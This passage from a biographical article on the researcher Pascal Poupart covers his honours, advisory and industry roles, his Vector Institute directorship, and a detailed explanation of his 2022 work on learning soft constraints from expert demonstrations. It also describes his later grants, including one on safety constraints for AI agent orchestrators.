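- Lili Mou worked with Poupart on generating text from tables of data. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Olga Vechtomova's group at the University of Waterloo in 2018 and 2019, and then became an assistant professor at the University of Alberta.

Poupart and Vechtomova also jointly supervised a doctoral student, Ankit Vadehra.

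### Honours and editorial work

Most of the honours in Poupart's own biography date from two periods, 2007 to 2008 and 2015 to 2018:

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Best paper award, International Conference on Vision Systems (ICVS) |
| 2007–2008 | Two Google research awards |
| 2008 | Early Researcher Award, Ontario Ministry of Research and Innovation |
| 2008 | Runner-up for best paper, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) |
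| 2015 | Best reviewer award, NIPS |
| 2015–2018 | Cheriton Faculty Fellowship, University of Waterloo |
| 2016 | Top reviewer award, ICML |
| 2016 | Gold medal, SAT Competition |
| 2017 | Silver medal, SAT Competition |
| 2017 | Runner-up for best student paper, SAT conference |
| 2017, 2021 | Outstanding performance awards, University of Waterloo |

The ICVS award went to *Assisting Persons with Dementia during Handwashing Using a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, by Hoey, Axel von Bertoldi, Poupart and Alex Mihailidis. The UAI paper was *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization*, by Marc Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart. It turned the search for a good controller into a problem of statistical inference. Like the planners in the thesis, this method could get stuck on mediocre controllers. In 2011, Poupart, Toussaint and Tobias Lang published a way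 to escape them.

The Ontario award ran until 2013, according to CIFAR. The University of Waterloo's *David R. Cheriton Faculty Fellowships in Computer Science* lists Poupart and Dan Brown as the fellows for 2015 to 2018. The fellowship supports leading computer science faculty at Waterloo.

Poupart has been on the editorial board of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* since 2009 and a guest editor of the *Machine Learning Journal* since 2012. In 2022 he became an action editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. He regularly serves as an area chair or senior programme committee member for the main AI conferences.

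### Into industry research

By 2017 Poupart had worked with Google, Intel, Ford and Huawei, among other companies, and he began to take formal advisory roles. He was a scientific advisor to ElementAI, a Montreal AI company, and to DialPad, which makes business phone software, from 2017 to 2018. He advised ProNavigator, which makes software for insurers, from 2017 to 2019. His Vector Institute biography also lists Scribendi, an editing company, without dates.

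Poupart then made a larger commitment to the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research lab, now called RBC Borealis. The lab announced that he and Marcus Brubaker of York University were joining as senior researchers. The announcement is undated, but it refers to the 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as recent, so it probably dates from late 2017 or early 2018. Poupart was to divide his time between the lab and his teaching, and his own team in Waterloo would work closely with the lab's Toronto centre. The bank presented financial services as a natural next application for his research. Poupart said he could continue the science he cared about while turning it into something the bank's customers would notice.

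The announcement gives his title only as senior researcher. According to his own biography, he was Research Director and Principal Research Scientist of the Waterloo lab from 2018 to 2020, so he may have received the higher title after he joined. His online publication list stops in 2018 and labels no papers as the lab's work. Neither his biography nor Vector's gives a reason for his departure in 2020. He kept his professorship throughout and had also held his CIFAR chair at Vector since 2018.

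## Vector, constraint learning and AI safety, 2018 to 2026

### The chair and the directorship

Poupart received his Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2018 and still held it in 2026. New chairs come with five years of funding for research and student training, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*. If the 2018 terms were the same, his first term ended around 2023. He was not among the seven Vector members who renewed their chairs in 2025-26, so he probably renewed his earlier, though neither CIFAR's profile nor his own biography mentions a renewal.

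He holds the chair at Vector, where he is one of 57 Faculty Members, 41 of them CIFAR chairs. According to the institute, Faculty Members get priority on its computing cluster and desk space for their labs, and they can supervise postdoctoral researchers there. Since 2022 he has also sat on the advisory board of the AI Institute for Advances in Optimization.

Poupart succeeded Daniel Roy as Vector's research director sometime between May 2025 and March 2026. His Vector biography still listed him only as a Faculty Member in May 2025, and an undated Vector post from before 2026 quotes Roy as research director. The University of Waterloo's *Pascal Poupart and Luis Ricardez-Sandoval receive $480k grant from BMO and Mitacs* (4 March 2026) identifies Poupart as research director.

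The appointment may be temporary. In June 2026 his Vector biography gave his title as Interim Research Director. The Vector Institute (2026) omitted "interim" when it announced a research partnership a month later, but Waterloo had already omitted it in March, so the change is little evidence that he had been confirmed in the post. An interim appointment at Vector can last about a year, as Graham Taylor's did in the same post from August 2021, according to the Vector Institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022).

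By December 2025 Vector was also looking for a Scientific Director. According to the Vector Institute's *Scientific Director* advertisement, this person would recruit and lead the faculty, speak for Vector's research and report to its president. That looks like the research director's job under a new title, and a later version of the advertisement describes the post as an existing vacancy. The listing had closed by April 2026, but Vector had probably not filled the post by June, when it still described Poupart as interim. It does not appear to have announced an appointment since.

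In July, Vector announced a partnership with South Korea's National AI Research Lab to exchange researchers and run joint projects. Poupart signed the agreement in Seoul on 5 July, at a workshop with researchers from Canada, South Korea and Japan. Kee-Eung Kim, who signed for the Korean side, is almost certainly the Kee-Eung Kim with whom Poupart had been writing papers on constrained POMDPs since 2011.

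### From given constraints to learned ones

One of those papers, which *Publications* lists under 2015, is *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Poupart, Aarti Malhotra, Pei Pei, Kim, Bongseok Goh and Michael Bowling. In such problems, the designer specifies in advance what to limit and what the limit is. For instance, a prompting device might have to help its user as much as possible while interrupting at most five times a day on average.

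The designer has to state the cost and the limit, which is often difficult. Good drivers keep a distance that depends on their speed, the traffic and the road, but few could write the rule down. Constraint learning takes examples of people acting well, along with the reward they are pursuing, and infers the limit they are respecting.

The older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward instead. That reward could include a penalty for driving too close, but enough progress along the road could outweigh the penalty, whereas no amount of progress permits breaking a limit. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that constraints can express safety requirements more strictly than rewards can, and that people often find constraints easier to interpret. Ashish Gaurav and Poupart were at Waterloo and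 Vector, Kasra Rezaee at Huawei in Canada, and Guiliang Liu at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

Most earlier methods learned hard constraints, which every run must satisfy. Gaurav and colleagues wanted to learn soft ones, which only have to hold on average. If the limit is 3 units of energy, a robot that uses 2 units on half its runs and 4 on the other half satisfies the soft constraint but violates the hard one. When the world is partly random, an agent can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero, so a hard constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Soft constraints also allow for noisy sensors and occasional expert mistakes.

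### Two alternating steps

The method needs a known reward r and a set of expert demonstrations. It looks for a constraint function c, which gives a cost to each action in each state. Write J(π, c) for the expected total discounted cost of following policy π, and J(π, r) for its expected total discounted reward. The algorithm keeps a list of the policies it has found and repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy π that maximizes J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) ≤ β, and add it to the list.
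2. Change c so that the cheapest policy on the list costs as much as possible, while keeping J(expert, c) ≤ β.

The limit β can be any fixed positive number, because multiplying both c and β by the same amount changes nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car follows another car for ten minutes. Each minute earns 3 points if the car follows closely, because it makes better progress, and 2 if it keeps its distance. The expert drivers average two close minutes per trip, with none on some trips and four on others. Let β be 2, let c give each kind of minute a cost between 0 and 1, and ignore discounting.

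At first both costs are zero, so the best policy follows closely for all ten minutes and earns 30 points. The experts earn only 22, which the algorithm treats as evidence that a constraint is limiting them. The second step sets the costs to make that policy's total cost as high as possible while keeping the experts' average at or below 2. A close minute now costs 1 and a distant one 0, so the policy's total is 10 and the experts' average is exactly 2.

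The algorithm then finds the best policy under the new constraint. This policy averages two close minutes per trip, as the experts do. No further change to c can raise the policy's cost above 2 without also raising the experts' cost above 2, so the search ends.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the two steps always end with a policy that behaves like the expert's, provided that no other policy earns exactly the same reward. Their actual program is a compromise. It has recordings of the expert but not the expert's policy, the list of policies can become very long, and the second step is hard to compute. The program therefore raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of the policies, instead of the cost of the cheapest. It does this by minimizing

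−J(mixture, c) + λ · max(0, J(expert, c) − β)

The first term raises the cost of what the program's own policies do. The second applies only when the experts exceed the limit, and λ sets its strength. This version is not guaranteed to match the expert, but it converged in the experiments.

The two terms can also conflict. As the program's policies improve, they spend more time in the same situations as the experts, and the first term then raises costs that the second lowers. Gaurav and colleagues reduced the conflict by giving less weight to runs that resemble the expert's, but they report that this helped only slightly.

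### Why several constraints fit the same data

In the driving example, a cost of 0.6 for a close minute and 0.1 for a distant one would fit equally well. The experts' average is still 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 2, and the best policy for a ten-minute trip still averages two close minutes. But on a twenty-minute trip, the original constraint allows two close minutes, while the alternative allows none because twenty distant minutes use up the limit of 2. Recordings of ten-minute trips cannot show which constraint is right. The algorithm picks the original because it assigns the tailgater a higher cost, but that is no reason to think real drivers follow it.

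If the experts slow down whenever they are close to another car, the constraint could be on speed, or on a combination of speed and distance, rather than on distance alone. There may also be no constraint, and the experts may simply dislike driving close to other cars. Because of that last possibility, Gaurav and colleagues assume that the reward is known and learn only one constraint. If the reward and several constraints were all unknown, far more combinations would explain the same behaviour.

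A mistake in the assumed reward would probably distort the learned constraint. Gaurav and colleagues expect something similar with imperfect experts, because the method would find a constraint that makes the experts' behaviour look optimal. If the recorded drivers were slow because they were tired, the car could learn that driving faster is forbidden.

### Testing the method

Gaurav and colleagues first used tasks where they had set the true constraint themselves and could check the answer. Two were small grids that an agent had to cross, and two were versions of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. They compared their method with inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), an earlier method for learning constraints with neural networks, and with a version of GAIL, a method for imitating an expert, that they had adapted to produce a constraint. The figures are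 averages over five runs, and lower is better:

| Task | Error in the constraint: new method | ICRL | GAIL | Difference from expert's behaviour: new method | ICRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 1.29 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.63 | 12.32 | 1.80 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 13.21 | 7.23 |

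The new method recovered the constraint most accurately on all four tasks, though its lead over ICRL on the first grid was small. The results for behaviour are less clear, because on the second grid and the first CartPole task the method's advantage over GAIL was much smaller than the variation between its own runs. ICRL did surprisingly badly, and Gaurav and colleagues suggest that it may need more careful tuning for each task, so the comparison may understate how well ICRL can perform.

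They also used recordings of real traffic on German highways, where the constraint was a function of the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. Nobody knows the true constraint for this traffic, so they checked how often the method assigned high costs to situations the recorded drivers had been in. It did so less often than the other two methods. This result is encouraging, but a constraint that forbade nothing would get a perfect score on this test.

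A little randomness in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, but too much made it worse. The method should take longer to train than the alternatives because it has to solve a new planning problem every time the constraint changes. Gaurav and colleagues say they have no definitive evidence on whether an agent that learns the constraint and then plans will act better than one that copies the expert. The best argument for learning the constraint is that a person can inspect it and an agent can use it with a different reward.

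### Safety for teams of AI agents

In December 2025 Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian of Carleton University received US$412,500 over two years to apply constraint learning to AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). The grant came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a funder whose focus areas include AI safety. The two researchers' doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher are also working on the project. Ganapathi Subramanian became a Vector Faculty Affiliate in 2025-26.

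The project is about orchestrators, which assign work to several AI agents and coordinate them. The university gives the example of an insurer that wants to automate its underwriting, customer service and claim approvals. Suppose a customer asks whether her husband's medical claim has gone through. The orchestrator sends the question to an agent that looks up claims, then passes the answer to an agent that writes emails. Both agents do their jobs correctly, but the insurer may have disclosed a medical record to someone with no right to see it. Checking each agent separately could easily miss this, because the mistake lies in how the orchestrator combined them.

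The team plans to build a dataset of safe and unsafe demonstrations, learn constraints from it, and use them to fine-tune the orchestrator. The constraints are meant to detect and prevent system failures, privacy leaks and harmful content. The researchers are most interested in unsafe behaviour that is implicit or that nobody has identified in advance. Developers have long trained language models on human feedback to make them refuse harmful requests, so the university draws too sharp a contrast between the team's focus on training and past research on safety during deployment.

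The unsafe demonstrations are an important difference from the 2022 paper, where the algorithm saw only good behaviour and had to produce its own bad examples. They should reduce the ambiguity. In the driving example, labelling a twenty-minute trip with two close minutes as unsafe would rule out the original constraint but not the alternative. But someone has to recognize a harm before labelling it. To catch harms that nobody has thought of, the learned constraint would have to generalize well beyond its examples, and the 2022 results provide little evidence about whether it can.

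The 2022 method would need other changes. It learns one constraint, while an insurer has many rules. It also enforces the constraint only on average, so an orchestrator could satisfy a privacy constraint and still occasionally leak a record. Gaurav and colleagues had already suggested learning constraints that hold with at least a chosen probability, which would suit privacy better.

When the university announced the grant, Poupart said that agentic systems open up exciting possibilities but "also introduce new safety risks", and thanked the funder for supporting work to explore and prevent them. He did not say there which risks concerned him most. The university's own examples are false information, privacy breaches and agents that fail at their tasks or break industry standards, all of which a company could face today. Poupart's remark shows that he takes the safety of AI agents seriously,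 but not what he thinks about catastrophic risk or regulation.

By March 2026 the University of Waterloo listed the safety of multi-agent orchestration among his notable projects, along with inverse constraint learning and reward-guided text generation. In reward-guided text generation, a second model scores possible continuations while a language model generates text, and the program favours those with higher scores. This lets a developer change the language model's output without retraining it. The orchestrator project instead changes the model itself through fine-tuning.

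### Other grants in 2026

In July 2026 Poupart received his next grant for work on agents, this time with a more commercial purpose. NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, gave C$170,000 and the insurer Manulife gave C$85,000, according to the University of Waterloo's *Pascal Poupart awarded $170k NSERC Alliance Grant to develop an agentic system* (2026). Over two years, his team will develop ways to check and correct agents' outputs, and to keep a group of agents working when customers' needs, software tools or the underlying models change. The team will first apply this work to insurance underwriting. Manulife is also providing synthetic data and simulated business environments, and the team plans to release its platform publicly.

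In his project with the Bank of Montreal (BMO) and Mitacs, Poupart returns to the methods of his earlier career. He and the chemical engineer Luis Ricardez-Sandoval received C$480,000 over four years to design processes for recycling rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for batteries and electronics. Recyclers recover little of these elements, partly because most discarded products contain them in low concentrations. The two professors plan to use constrained reinforcement learning to keep a plant within its operating limits, and partially observable and Bayesian methods to plan when parts of the process are unobserved or uncertain. The grant will help train four doctoral students and one master's student.

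A smaller grant, C$50,000 from the bank CIBC, supports Poupart's doctoral student William Loh. Loh is working on models that make predictions from tables mixing categories, numbers, dates and sums of money, according to the University of Waterloo's *CIBC funding supports PhD sponsorship for AI research* (2026). Poupart said Loh would develop a general-purpose agent for prediction tasks, especially predicting events.
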